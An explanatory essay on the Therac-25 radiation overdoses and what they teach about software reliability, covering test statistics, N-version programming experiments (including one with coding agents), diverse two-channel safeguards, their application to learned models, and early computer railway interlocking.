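After the Marietta accident, the hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could run in electron mode without sweeping the beam. AECL's engineers called back three days later and said it could not. In Hamilton, the machine stopped and displayed "no dose", and the operator pressed P to continue, as usual. She did so four times before the machine suspended the treatment.

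AECL could not reproduce the Hamilton fault. It suspected a turntable switch, redesigned the position signal so that a single failed switch could not give the program a false position, and told hospitals that its analysis indicated an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. Leveson and Turner suggest that the company may have multiplied the failure probability of a switch, typically 10⁻⁵, by those of the other interlocks. That calculation would be valid only if the failures were independent and the software were correct.

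When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn in December 1985, the staff did not suspect the accelerator because of the improvement AECL had promised, the hospital's physicist later wrote. They looked for other explanations and X-rayed her heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes. AECL replied to their enquiry with two pages of technical reasons why the Therac-25 could not have caused the injury, and said there had apparently been no similar cases. But AECL had known about the Hamilton accident since July, and the Marietta patient had filed her lawsuit in November.

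### Eight seconds at Tyler

The operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler was experienced and typed quickly. Most of her patients received X-rays, so on March 21 she typed "x" out of habit when the prescription was for electrons. She moved the cursor up, changed the letter to "e" and pressed the return key until she was back at the bottom of the screen. The screen displayed "beam ready", and she switched the beam on. Three weeks later she made the same correction for another patient. Leveson and Turner reconstruct what the program did from AECL's description to the FDA:

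1. The operator types "x". The task that handles the keyboard stores the choice in a shared variable two bytes long.
2. The set-up task reads one of the bytes, looks up the beam settings for X-rays and starts adjusting the magnets that bend the beam. This takes about 8 seconds.
3. During those 8 seconds the set-up task runs a delay routine several times. The routine looks for edits only while a certain flag is on, and it turns the flag off at the end of its first run. It misses any later edit.
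4. Meanwhile the operator reaches the bottom of the screen, and the keyboard task marks data entry as complete. She goes back up, changes "x" to "e" and returns before the 8 seconds are over. The screen and the shared variable now both show electrons.
5. The task that controls the turntable reads the other byte and moves the electron equipment into place.
6. The set-up task finishes with the magnets, finds data entry marked as complete and moves on. It never looks up the settings for electrons.

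The beam was now set for X-rays, but the turntable was in the position for electrons. No part of the program appears to have compared the two. The "complete" mark was also misleading, because it recorded only that the cursor had once reached the bottom line, not that it was still there.

The fault would not have occurred if the operator had typed more slowly. Before AECL installed the first machine, operators had complained about retyping the treatment data, so the company made entry faster by letting them copy existing values with the return key.

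AECL's engineers tested the Tyler machine for a day after the March accident but could not reproduce the fault. After the April accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce it. Hager needed practice before he could type fast enough to trigger it at will. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

As its first remedy, the company sent hospitals a letter telling them to take the cap off the cursor-up key and fix the switch contacts open with electrical tape. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger.

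### A counter at Yakima

A different fault caused the overdose of January 1987. The operator at Yakima had turned the turntable to the field-light position to check the patient's alignment. He then gave the "set" command, which should have brought the X-ray equipment into place.

While the machine was getting ready, a test routine ran several hundred times, adding 1 to a counter on each run. Another routine read the counter and checked the turntable's position only if the value was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which can hold only numbers from 0 to 255, so adding 1 to 255 brought it back to 0. As a result, on every 256th run the program skipped the check and recorded no fault.

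The "set" command arrived at such a moment, and the program allowed the full 25-million-volt beam with the mirror in its path instead of the target. Tasks started every tenth of a second, so if the test ran once in each cycle, this could happen for a tenth of a second about every 26 seconds.

Unlike at Tyler, the software at Yakima had a check, and it normally worked. AECL fixed the fault by setting the check's variable to a fixed non-zero value on each run instead of adding 1 to it. Ed Miller, an FDA official, thought the same fault had probably caused the Hamilton accident. Leveson and Turner also consider software a more likely cause there than a failed switch, but nobody proved it.

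### Why the dose monitors read low

An ion chamber measures radiation by collecting the electric charge that the radiation frees in a gas. If the radiation is too intense, many of the charges recombine before the electrodes can collect them, and the reading falls far below the true dose. The unswept beam at high current saturated the Therac-25's chambers in this way. At Tyler in March, the console showed 6 units delivered out of the 202 requested. The operator took this for an underdose and pressed P, as she normally did. The machine fired again as the patient was getting up from the table to look for help. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

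Hager had the same difficulty when he tried to measure the dose from the fault. His first reading was about 804 rads, but after adjusting for saturation he found that the dose was above 4,000. In the field-light position, the turntable put no ion chamber in the beam's path because the designers expected no beam there. The Yakima console showed only the 7 rads from two earlier exposures used to check the patient's position.

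The machine at Tyler stopped itself only after three consecutive high readings, which took 0.3 seconds. If 25,000 rads arrived evenly over that time, the patient had received his prescribed 180 rads after about 2 milliseconds. The console then displayed "Malfunction 54", which an AECL technician later testified meant a dose that was either too high or too low. The program treated the malfunction as a pause, so the operator, who also saw a misleading number, could continue treatment by pressing a key.

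These monitors were the opposite of fail-safe. An overload made them report too little radiation, which invited the operator to deliver more.

### The same fault in the Therac-20

A radiation therapy centre at the University of Chicago used a Therac-20 to teach students. Ever since the centre acquired the machine, it had blown fuses and tripped circuit breakers whenever a new class started, sometimes three times a week, and then run normally for months. After the Tyler accidents, the centre's physicist, Frank Borger, investigated whether it had the Therac-25's fault. Two months later he established that particular sequences of edits blew the fuses. New students made many kinds of typing mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, which triggered the same programming error that had killed two patients in Texas.

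The Therac-20's independent circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the error harmed no one. Leveson and Turner describe it as merely a nuisance on that machine. The comparison is strong evidence about this one fault because the cause of the different outcomes is known, though it is not a controlled experiment, since the two machines differed in many other ways. It cannot show whether the Therac-20's interlocks would also have stopped the fault at Yakima.

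The fuses also hid the software error. In a microwave oven, a fuse that blows because of a stuck interlock leads a technician to the parts that need replacing, but in Chicago nobody connected the blown fuses with the program. By protecting patients from the error, the interlocks prevented the injuries that would have exposed it. AECL then reused some of the Therac-20's routines in the Therac-25, which lacked the same circuits. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know about the reuse until the error turned up in both machines. The older machines' good record showed only that the software was safe with the interlocks in place.

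### The single-pulse circuit and other repairs

AECL sent the FDA its first plan for correcting the Therac-25 in June 1986 and its fifth and last revision in July 1987. The second Yakima accident happened in between. According to an AECL manager, changes already planned after Tyler would have prevented it, but nobody had installed them yet. In February 1987 the FDA declared the machine defective and had AECL recommend that hospitals stop using it for routine treatment. Correcting the two known errors was not enough because, according to an internal FDA memo, the agency could not find every way the software might fail, and there might be other dangerous faults.

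The most important repair was a hardware circuit that shut off the beam after a single pulse above a fixed limit. The circuit responded to the radiation itself, whatever software error had caused it. It blocked the trigger to the modulator, the part that supplies the accelerator's pulses, without relying on the software. Only administrative staff could reset it. Leveson and Turner describe it as protection against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors.

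The circuit had its own logic and its own means of stopping the beam, and the program could not alter it, but it took its signal from the existing ion chambers. When the turntable was in the field-light position, no chamber was in the beam, so the circuit might have missed an overdose like the one at Yakima. A clinic in Halifax had already installed a fixed ion chamber on its own initiative, and Yakima was adding one. AECL planned to offer the fixed chamber to other clinics as an option.

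Other repairs dealt with the turntable. The machine would no longer produce a beam with the turntable in the field-light position or between positions, which covered the Yakima fault. That alone would not have helped at Tyler, where the turntable was in a permitted position but the beam was wrong for it, so another interlock, connected to the bending magnet, ensured that the target and flattener were in place for X-rays. AECL also added a potentiometer, a sensor that gave operators a separate reading of the turntable's exact position. A consultant for the Hamilton clinic had suggested one in September 1985, and Canada's Radiation Protection Bureau had asked for an independent turntable interlock that November, before either accident at Tyler.

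The plan also changed the program so that any fault in the dose system suspended the treatment and the operator had to enter all the settings again. Explanations replaced the numbered malfunction messages, and the plan listed 23 smaller software changes.

*Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, reports that AECL's new safety analysis, which accompanied these repairs, included software and assigned a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour to every kind of software error. If the 1983 figure for selecting the wrong energy was also a rate per hour, the new rate was ten million times higher. As the sidebar points out, a single rate for all software errors is still hard to justify, because it is like using one rate for every fault in a car.

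AECL also hired a consultant to inspect the code. He found no path that would make the beam shut-off, symmetry control or dose calibration work incorrectly. He also found none in the code for sweeping the beam and selecting its energy, but that code was too complex for the inspection to give high confidence in it. AECL added interlocks independent of the computer for those two functions. This is a practical way to decide where a safeguard outside the program is worth adding, although it depends on the inspector recognising which code he cannot judge.

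### What Leveson and Turner blamed

Leveson and Turner blame the accidents on AECL's overconfidence in software, removal of interlocks, poor programming practices, unrealistic risk figures and failure to follow up reports of injuries. They object to accounts that blame only a software error. If software were the whole cause, they argue, the only remedies would be to write perfect programs or to keep computers out of dangerous machines, and they consider both conclusions too pessimistic.

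The correspondence supports them on the last point. AECL did not investigate the Marietta accident when it learned of the lawsuit, and Hager said AECL staff told him in March 1986 that they knew of no overdoses. Hospitals had no legal duty to report such accidents then, so they heard about accidents elsewhere mainly from one another. When the Vancouver clinic installed its own interlock on the current from the electron gun, AECL called it redundant. With better reporting, the machine might have been taken out of use after the first or second accident, whatever safeguards it lacked.

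Reusing software also created false confidence in its safety. Leveson and Turner argue that safety depends on the whole system in which a program runs, but engineers often assume that a program is safe because it has been used for years. The same error was harmless in the Therac-20 because that machine had hardware interlocks.

Hardware interlocks can protect against software faults that nobody has found, which is a better argument for keeping them than the carelessness of a programmer. AECL corrected the Tyler fault and then discovered another at Yakima, and neither the company nor the FDA could say how many more there were. The single-pulse circuit reduced the danger even though that number was unknown. The Therac-25 is arguably a poor test of what software can do, because one person wrote most of the program, AECL produced very little documentation, and a few lines comparing the beam settings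 with the turntable's position could have stopped the Tyler overdoses. Leveson and Turner accept that software can contain some of the protection against its own errors.

### Leveson's view in 2017

In *The Therac-25* (2017), published thirty years after the accidents, Leveson reports that designers of medical devices, aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons often replace hardware backups with software, and that software often controls the backups that remain. She also says that radiation overdoses of a related kind have continued.

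Her strongest criticism is of risk calculations. In every accident involving software that she had investigated or read about, somebody had used a probability to persuade managers that the accident could not happen. Her sample consists of accidents, so it shows that people can keep believing a reassuring number despite contrary evidence, as they did at Yakima, but not how often such calculations are right.

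As an alternative she points to SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only verifiable evidence and excludes predicted probabilities. The Navy lost a submarine every three years on average before the programme began in 1963, and by her account it lost no SUBSAFE submarine in the next 54 years. That record reflects everything the programme changed, not just its rule about probabilities.

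Leveson and Turner noted in 1993 that the Therac-25 accidents were unusual in involving coding errors. Leveson writes that almost all accidents involving software come from mistakes in the requirements, where the program does what its designers asked but they asked for the wrong thing. She wants engineers to spend less effort proving that code meets its requirements and more finding out which requirements safety depends on. Interlocks can also be built to the wrong requirements. AECL's improved turntable switches of 1985 were meant to report the turntable's position correctly, but a correct position gave no protection at Tyler because nobody had required the beam to match the position.

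## What testing can show about software and what a second safeguard adds, 1985–2026

AECL estimated a one in 100 billion chance that the Therac-25's computer would select the wrong energy, and the company's quality assurance manager defended the software by citing 2,700 hours of use. Basic statistics can show what failure rate such a record supports. Related calculations show how much a second safeguard adds, which depends largely on whether the two safeguards fail on the same occasions.

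### Counting clean tests

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the demands it meets, and testers try it on n demands picked at random. The chance that it handles all of them correctly is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1 in 1,000, this chance drops below 1% once n reaches 4,603. Testers who see about 4,600 demands handled without a failure can therefore claim, with 99% confidence, that the program fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000. The 99% means that a program with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 or more has at most about a 1% chance of passing the test.

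When p is small, the number of tests needed is close to 4.6/p, so a claim ten times as strong takes ten times as many tests. The same formula applies to hours of continuous running if the failure rate is constant.

| Claim at 99% confidence | Clean tests or hours needed | Time for one copy running continuously |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 6 months |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 | 5 years |
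| Below 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 525 years |
| Below 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 525,000 years |

Even if AECL's 2,700 hours had been failure-free, they would have supported only the claim that the failure rate was below about one in 590 hours.

The last row of the table applies to airliners. Regulators expect no catastrophic failure during the operating life of all aircraft of one type, which Bloomfield and Rushby translate into a rate of about one failure per billion hours.

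The formula also depends on conditions that testers may not meet. They have to draw their tests from the same mix of situations the program will face in service, reproduce those situations faithfully, and have a reliable way of judging each result, called an oracle. For the claim of 1 in 1,000, a single failure during testing raises the number of tests needed from 4,600 to about 6,600, provided the developers don't change the program. Normally they correct the fault, and the corrected program is a different one with no test record.

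In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a study for NASA, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that should fail on no more than one 10-hour flight in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement runs for an average of 10 billion hours before failing, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

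Butler and Finelli allow one exception. Testing can support very strong claims if a system receives inputs rarely and each test runs quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, reaching the same target would take 1.3 years. They set this case aside because flight controls take ten or more inputs a second, but it resembles the case of a safeguard that acts only in emergencies. If simulating one reactor emergency takes ten minutes, a hundred computers could run 46,000 simulations in just over three days, enough to support a failure probability below 1 in 10,000.

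In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their own work, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that fast, cheap computers have made such testing practical. Running more tests does not settle the remaining doubt about whether the simulator and the oracle are right. They also correct the common misreading that they had set a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 on what anyone can claim for software. The claim an assessor can make depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can pay for.

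### Finding faults and fixing them

Testing would still take impractically long if developers fixed the faults they found and extrapolated from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its developers had removed one fault, and on fewer than 0.1% after they had removed six. Extending the trend, Butler and Finelli estimated that reaching the aircraft target would mean removing 23 faults, and that finding the last of them would take 340,000 years of testing. For five other programs, the estimates ranged from about 50,000 to 680,000 years.

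Testing first finds the faults that cause frequent failures, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it helps less. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) report that by the 40th failure of a military-style command and control system, testers had run it for about 22 times its estimated average time to the next failure. By the 130th failure, the ratio had risen to 70. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

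Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can add a new fault of any severity, so developers can trust the repaired program only after it has run for a long time without showing one. Most models of the repair process assume instead that every repair works.

### What knowledge of the design adds

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an observer should expect after watching a program run for t hours without failing, if she knows nothing else about it. They calculate the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing as

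t / (t + s).

For another t hours, this is one half. To be 99% sure of the next 100 hours, she needs 9,900 clean hours first.

Engineers usually know more about a program than its test results. They can read the code, keep the design simple, and prove mathematically that parts of the program meet their specification. Reviewing the design gives them some confidence that the program has no relevant faults, and a feasible amount of testing then covers the possibility that they are wrong.

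Bloomfield and Rushby use conservative Bayesian inference to combine prior confidence in a program with evidence from testing. Bayesian methods revise a probability as evidence arrives. The conservative version requires only one belief from an assessor, such as 95% confidence that the program has no faults, and uses worst-case values for everything else. The remaining 5% is the chance that the program has a fault, whose failure rate is unknown. Testing will probably reveal a fault with a high failure rate, and one with an extremely low rate will probably never matter, so the method uses the most dangerous rate in between.

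For example, take n clean hours of testing followed by 10n hours of use. The worst faulty program has a 79% chance of getting through the tests and then a 91% chance of failing in use. The chance of a failure in use is

(0.05 × 0.79 × 0.91) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.79) = 0.036,

or less than 4%. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb that n clean hours support another 10n comes from reasoning of this kind. The table compares different starting beliefs. In the lower two rows, the percentages are the lowest that are consistent with the belief.

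| Belief before n clean hours of testing | Chance of no failure in the next n hours | Chance of no failure in the next 10n hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 9% |
| 50% confident that there are no faults | 83% | 60% |
| 95% confident that there are no faults | 98.7% | 96.4% |

Nearly all the assurance in the bottom row comes from the assessor's starting belief. Before any testing, an assessor who is 95% confident that a program has no faults gives it at least a 95% chance of never failing. The tests add 3.7 percentage points to the probability that it runs without failure for the next n hours, and 1.4 points for the next 10n. They add much more for an assessor who starts at 50%.

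Bloomfield and Rushby use the rule to put an aircraft into service in stages. A new type might fly 100,000 hours in total in its first year, which 10,000 hours of testing can support. That flying then supports more hours in the second year, and so on. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, objects to this method when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when there is good reason for the starting belief. He also notes that early passengers bear a greater risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree but reply that the risk is tolerable in every year.

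The 95% is hard to justify. One possible basis is the track record of the developers' methods. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded on all of k earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance of success on the next is (k + 1)/(k + 2). A 95% chance therefore requires 18 successes in 18 projects. Success here means that the program reached the extreme reliability that testing cannot confirm, so few methods could show such a record.

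Formal proof is stronger evidence, but a proof can contain mistakes, and it applies to a mathematical description of the program and its surroundings that may not match the real ones. Leveson observed that in software accidents the program often does what its designers asked for. A proof cannot detect that they asked for the wrong thing. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed. By 2011 the tools had improved, but Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

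An assessor needs that missing number. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, accept that assessors will continue to rely on expert judgment in its place, because claims about safety are rarely certain.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

If engineers cannot show that one program is good enough, they can write several and have them vote, as the channels of a reactor's protection system do. In this method, called N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. If three versions each failed independently on one input in a million, two or more would fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system running once a second would then have about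 a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. If the failures were not independent, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

In the mid-1980s John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes how 27 students at two American universities each wrote a Pascal program from one specification. The program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch a missile against an incoming threat. It checked 15 conditions, mostly geometric, and produced 241 true-or-false results. The students were not allowed to discuss the task with each other.

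Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests. They counted a failure if any of the 241 results for an input differed. The inputs represented unusual events, and they estimated that a million of these corresponded to about twenty years of real operation.

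Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reworked the data.

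About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, but forgot that the angle can be 180 degrees as well as 0. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another program to fail 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The student with the most real-time programming experience also made some of the same mistakes as others.

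Knight and Leveson showed that multiplying the failure probabilities of separately written programs can greatly overstate their combined reliability. By Butler and Finelli's account, other researchers' experiments confirmed this. Knight and Leveson studied only one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines written by mostly inexperienced programmers, and they did not conclude that using several versions is useless.

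### Why separate programmers fail together

In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee published a model of how programs can fail on the same inputs, even if their programmers never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. They defined an input's difficulty as the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version will fail on it.

Suppose that 1% of inputs each defeat a version with probability 0.1 and that no version ever fails on the rest. A single version then fails on

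0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

of inputs, or 1 in 1,000. If two versions failed independently, they would fail together on 1 input in a million. In fact they fail together on

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

of inputs, or 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. The failure of one version is a sign that the input is hard, and on a hard input the other version fails one time in ten.

In general, the chance of a joint failure is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. Failures are independent only if every input is equally hard.

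Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to versions that teams develop by different methods, so that an input can be hard for one version and easy for the other. If the 1% of inputs that are hard for one version were all easy for the other, the two would never fail together. Nuclear designers aim for this when they let one channel respond to temperature and another to pressure. There is much less reason to expect it when a second team solves the same problem from the same specification. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues note in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* that even when designers use unlike systems, it is easy to claim that the pair is more reliable than either member, but hard to work out how reliable it is.

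Testing the pair directly doesn't solve the problem either. Butler and Finelli imagine two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. After 100 years of testing, engineers would probably have seen no joint failure. They might conclude that the versions fail independently and calculate a joint failure rate hundreds of times too low.

### Forty-eight programs by coding agents

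Coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs from written instructions, can produce extra versions with little effort. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with five agent systems, 23 underlying models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests.

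More than half of these, 27, made no mistakes in a million tests. The rest failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. At least two programs failed on 429 inputs, when about 115 would have been expected. Some programs written in different languages by different companies' models failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is larger when the points form an obtuse triangle.

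Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and counted the inputs on which at least two members failed. A single program averaged 387 failures and a group averaged 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents.

These averages somewhat overstate the benefit of voting. One program alone failed 10,469 times, and without it the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting removed that program's isolated failures, which helps when nobody knows in advance which program is bad. Similarly, 10,296 of the groups that never failed contained at least two programs that never failed, so the vote could not go wrong. Of the other 7,000 groups, 1,548 (22%) had no failures. The worst groups failed 419 times because two of their programs shared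 a mistake and outvoted the third.

If a system has a safe state, designers can make it enter that state when two programs disagree, instead of relying on a majority vote. Knight and Leveson describe a signalling system around Gothenburg, Sweden, that runs two separately written programs and turns the signals red if their results differ. A mistake in only one program therefore stops trains without endangering them. Trains can be endangered only if both programs make the same mistake, which the experiments show is common enough to matter.

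Airbus has also used dissimilar programs in its flight controls. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) report that these systems have flown a great deal with apparently no critical failures. This record is good evidence that the aircraft are safe, but it does not show how much of their safety comes from the dissimilar programs.

### A complex channel with a simple one

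Littlewood and Rushby propose making one channel much simpler than the other. The idea grew out of work on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of code, because it also tests itself and manages its own spare parts. Nobody thought they could plausibly claim that so much code was free of faults, so the requirement was a failure probability of no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hardwired and does much less, so it is simple enough that an engineer might reasonably claim it has no design faults.

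An assessor can therefore ask a different question about each channel. For the complex channel, she estimates pA, the probability that it fails on a random demand. For the simple channel, she estimates pB, the probability that it is not perfect, meaning that it has some design fault that could ever cause a dangerous failure. Littlewood and Rushby prove that

probability that the whole system fails on a demand ≤ pA × pB.

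The proof starts from the fact that the system fails only if both channels fail, and the simple channel can fail only if it is imperfect, meaning that it contains a fault. The system's failure probability therefore cannot exceed the probability that the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Once pA, the probability of the first event, and pB, the probability of the second, are known, the two events are independent and their probabilities can be multiplied. This would not work with the failure probabilities of the two channels, because a hard demand makes both likelier to fail. But a demand has no effect on whether the simple channel contains a fault, which was settled when it was designed.

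Take a complex channel that fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and a simple one with a 1% chance of being imperfect. The bound is

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000.

If the second channel were also complex and also failed on 1 demand in 1,000, and nobody knew how often the two failed together, an assessor could guarantee only that the pair would fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The bound of 1 in 100,000 is pessimistic because it assumes that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does.

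For the most demanding systems, the result still requires strong confidence in the simple channel. Littlewood and Strigini give the requirement for Sizewell B's protection as a 1 in 10 million chance of failure on demand. If the complex channel's chance of failure is 1 in 1,000, an assessor would have to put the chance of any fault in the simple one at no more than 1 in 10,000. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, extend the argument to a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

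The multiplication is valid only if either channel can make the machine safe without the other and very little equipment connects them, since a fault in that equipment could disable both. The result covers only design faults. Parts of a hardwired channel can still break, so an assessor has to add the probability of that to pB. If the simple channel is broken on 1 demand in 1,000, independently of the other channel, the bound in the example rises by a tenth.

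The most awkward assumption is that the assessor knows pA and pB. She has only estimates, and the same misunderstanding can spoil both. Suppose she is 99% sure that the engineers have understood the hazard. If they have, pA is 1 in 2,000 and pB is 1 in 200. If they have not, pA is 1 in 20 and pB is 1 in 2. Her average estimates are then close to 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, as before, and multiplying them gives 1 in 100,000. But the correct calculation multiplies within each case and then takes the average:

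0.99 × (1/2,000 × 1/200) + 0.01 × (1/20 × 1/2) = 0.00025,

or 1 in 4,000, about 25 times worse. Littlewood and Rushby recognise this dependence and show that, under assumptions they consider plausible, three estimates are enough to allow for it.

The second channel helps in the formula because it is simple enough that it could plausibly be perfect. Littlewood and Strigini argue that building a safeguard "in hardware instead" is usually no solution, because hardware that does a complicated job is as hard to check as a program that does the same job. They concede that working in hardware may discourage designers from adding complexity. For a function as simple as cutting off a beam above a fixed dose, either a relay circuit or a few lines of separate code could plausibly be perfect.

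### The price of false alarms

When either channel can stop the machine, either can also stop it by mistake. A second channel therefore adds its own spurious trips to those of the first, though it also makes a missed danger less likely. Littlewood and Rushby warn about spurious trips and analyse them separately.

Suppose a plant needs an emergency shutdown once in ten years, and adding a simple channel reduces the chance of missing it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. The channel then prevents about one missed shutdown in 10,000 years. If it also causes one false shutdown every ten years, it causes about 1,000 false shutdowns for each missed shutdown it prevents.

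Adding a second safeguard is still worthwhile if an accident costs more than 1,000 times as much as a false shutdown, as it would for a nuclear reactor. It may not be worthwhile for a machine that can do only modest damage. The calculation also changes if stopping is dangerous. For example, a false alarm that shuts down an aircraft's engine can cause the kind of accident the safeguard is meant to prevent.

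Voting within a channel, such as the two-out-of-four arrangement in reactors, removes most false alarms caused by a single faulty sensor. It does not help if the designers set the limit too close to normal operation, because then all the sensors correctly signal a stop.

### Ten thousand clean tasks

The formulas for counting clean tests do not depend on how a program was made, so they also apply to a learned model, which gets its behaviour from training on examples rather than from a programmer's instructions. If such a model has completed 10,000 tasks without a serious failure, its failure probability is below 4.6 in 10,000 at 99% confidence. An observer who knows nothing else should give even odds that the next 10,000 tasks will also be clean. If a company then gives the model a million tasks, the earlier record is consistent with as many as 460 serious failures.

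Testing alone can establish an upper limit of 1 in 2,200 on the failure rate. That is good enough for many jobs in which a failure has minor consequences or a person can undo it, and it may be lower than the failure rate of the people who did the work before. It is too weak a limit for a task in which one failure could kill someone.

The record also has to include enough of the tasks the model will be used for. Suppose that only 100 of the 10,000 tasks involved payments. A model that mishandled 1 payment in 100 would have had a 37% chance of handling all of them correctly, so the record is weak evidence about payments. If the company now uses the model only for payments, the failure rate may be more than 20 times the limit of 1 in 2,200.

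If no kind of task becomes more than k times as common as it was, the failure probability rises by at most a factor of k. Payments here went from 1% of tasks to all of them, so k is 100 and the upper limit on the failure probability rises from 0.046% to 4.6%. This rule gives no limit for a kind of task that never occurred in the record. It also assumes that nobody is choosing tasks to make the model fail.

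After a small correction to an ordinary program, engineers can compare the old and new code and argue that most of the behaviour is unchanged. This argument is harder to make for a new version of the model, because retraining can alter a model's behaviour anywhere, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider the internal workings of such models too opaque for the detailed understanding that the argument needs. A cautious developer would therefore restart the count of clean tasks at zero. Developers can run the 10,000 old tasks again, but success is weaker evidence than the first time if they used those tasks to train the new model or to choose it over other candidates.

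The new version may well be better than the old one. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet of aircraft considerably safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect. Updates to a learned model may have the same effect. However, the developers cannot use the old version's record to show how reliable the new one is.

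The opacity also rules out the shortcut that works for aircraft. Conservative Bayesian inference needs a justified belief that a program has no faults, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not think anyone can have that belief about a learned model. They would rather surround the model with simpler guards. Using a second model to check the first could help, as voting did among the coding agents' programs. But models from different companies made the same mistakes there, so nobody should multiply their failure probabilities. (That experiment tested programs that models had written, not models checking each other's decisions, so it is indirect evidence.)

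Littlewood and Rushby's bound applies more directly. Suppose that a small program outside the model blocks every payment above a fixed amount, and that reviewers are 99% confident that it has no faults. If the model attempts such a payment by mistake in 1 task in 2,200, the chance that one goes through on a given task is at most

1/2,200 × 1/100 = 1/220,000.

Now the developers replace the model with one whose behavior nobody knows. In the worst case, it attempts a forbidden payment on every task. The bound then rises to 1 in 100 but no higher, because the reviewers' evidence about the small program did not depend on the model. This figure is the chance that the program has any fault, not the share of forbidden payments that will get through. The bound holds only if the model cannot alter the program or pay by another route, and it does not cover a payment to the wrong person that is below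 the limit.

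## Regulators decide when a computer may carry a safety function, 1985–2026

In the 1980s regulators began to let computers perform safety functions previously performed by relays, cables and switches. The best case for doing so comes from railway signals and airliners, where computers have done this work for about forty years. Nuclear regulators were harder to convince, and several required a second safeguard that did not depend on the same software.

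### Three processors at Leamington Spa

By the 1970s relays had replaced lever frames at Britain's busier junctions. Unlike Saxby's levers, they could detect trains, because a train's wheels short-circuit a small current in the rails. But a large signal box needed rooms full of relays, which were expensive to build and maintain.

British Rail and two signalling manufacturers developed a replacement, Solid State Interlocking (SSI). According to Rail Engineer's *Forty years of Solid State Interlocking* (2025), SSI first controlled conventional signals at Leamington Spa on September 8, 1985. The program is the same at every site, and a separate set of data describes the local track and does the job of a locking table. When a signaller asks for a route, the program uses these data to check that the points are free to move, the track is clear and no conflicting route is in use.

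Three processors each carry out every safety-critical operation, and the system acts on the result that at least two agree on. If one breaks down, the other two keep the junction running. All three run the same program, so the vote protects against a broken part but not against a programming mistake. To avoid programming mistakes, British Rail relied on keeping the program small and checking it thoroughly.

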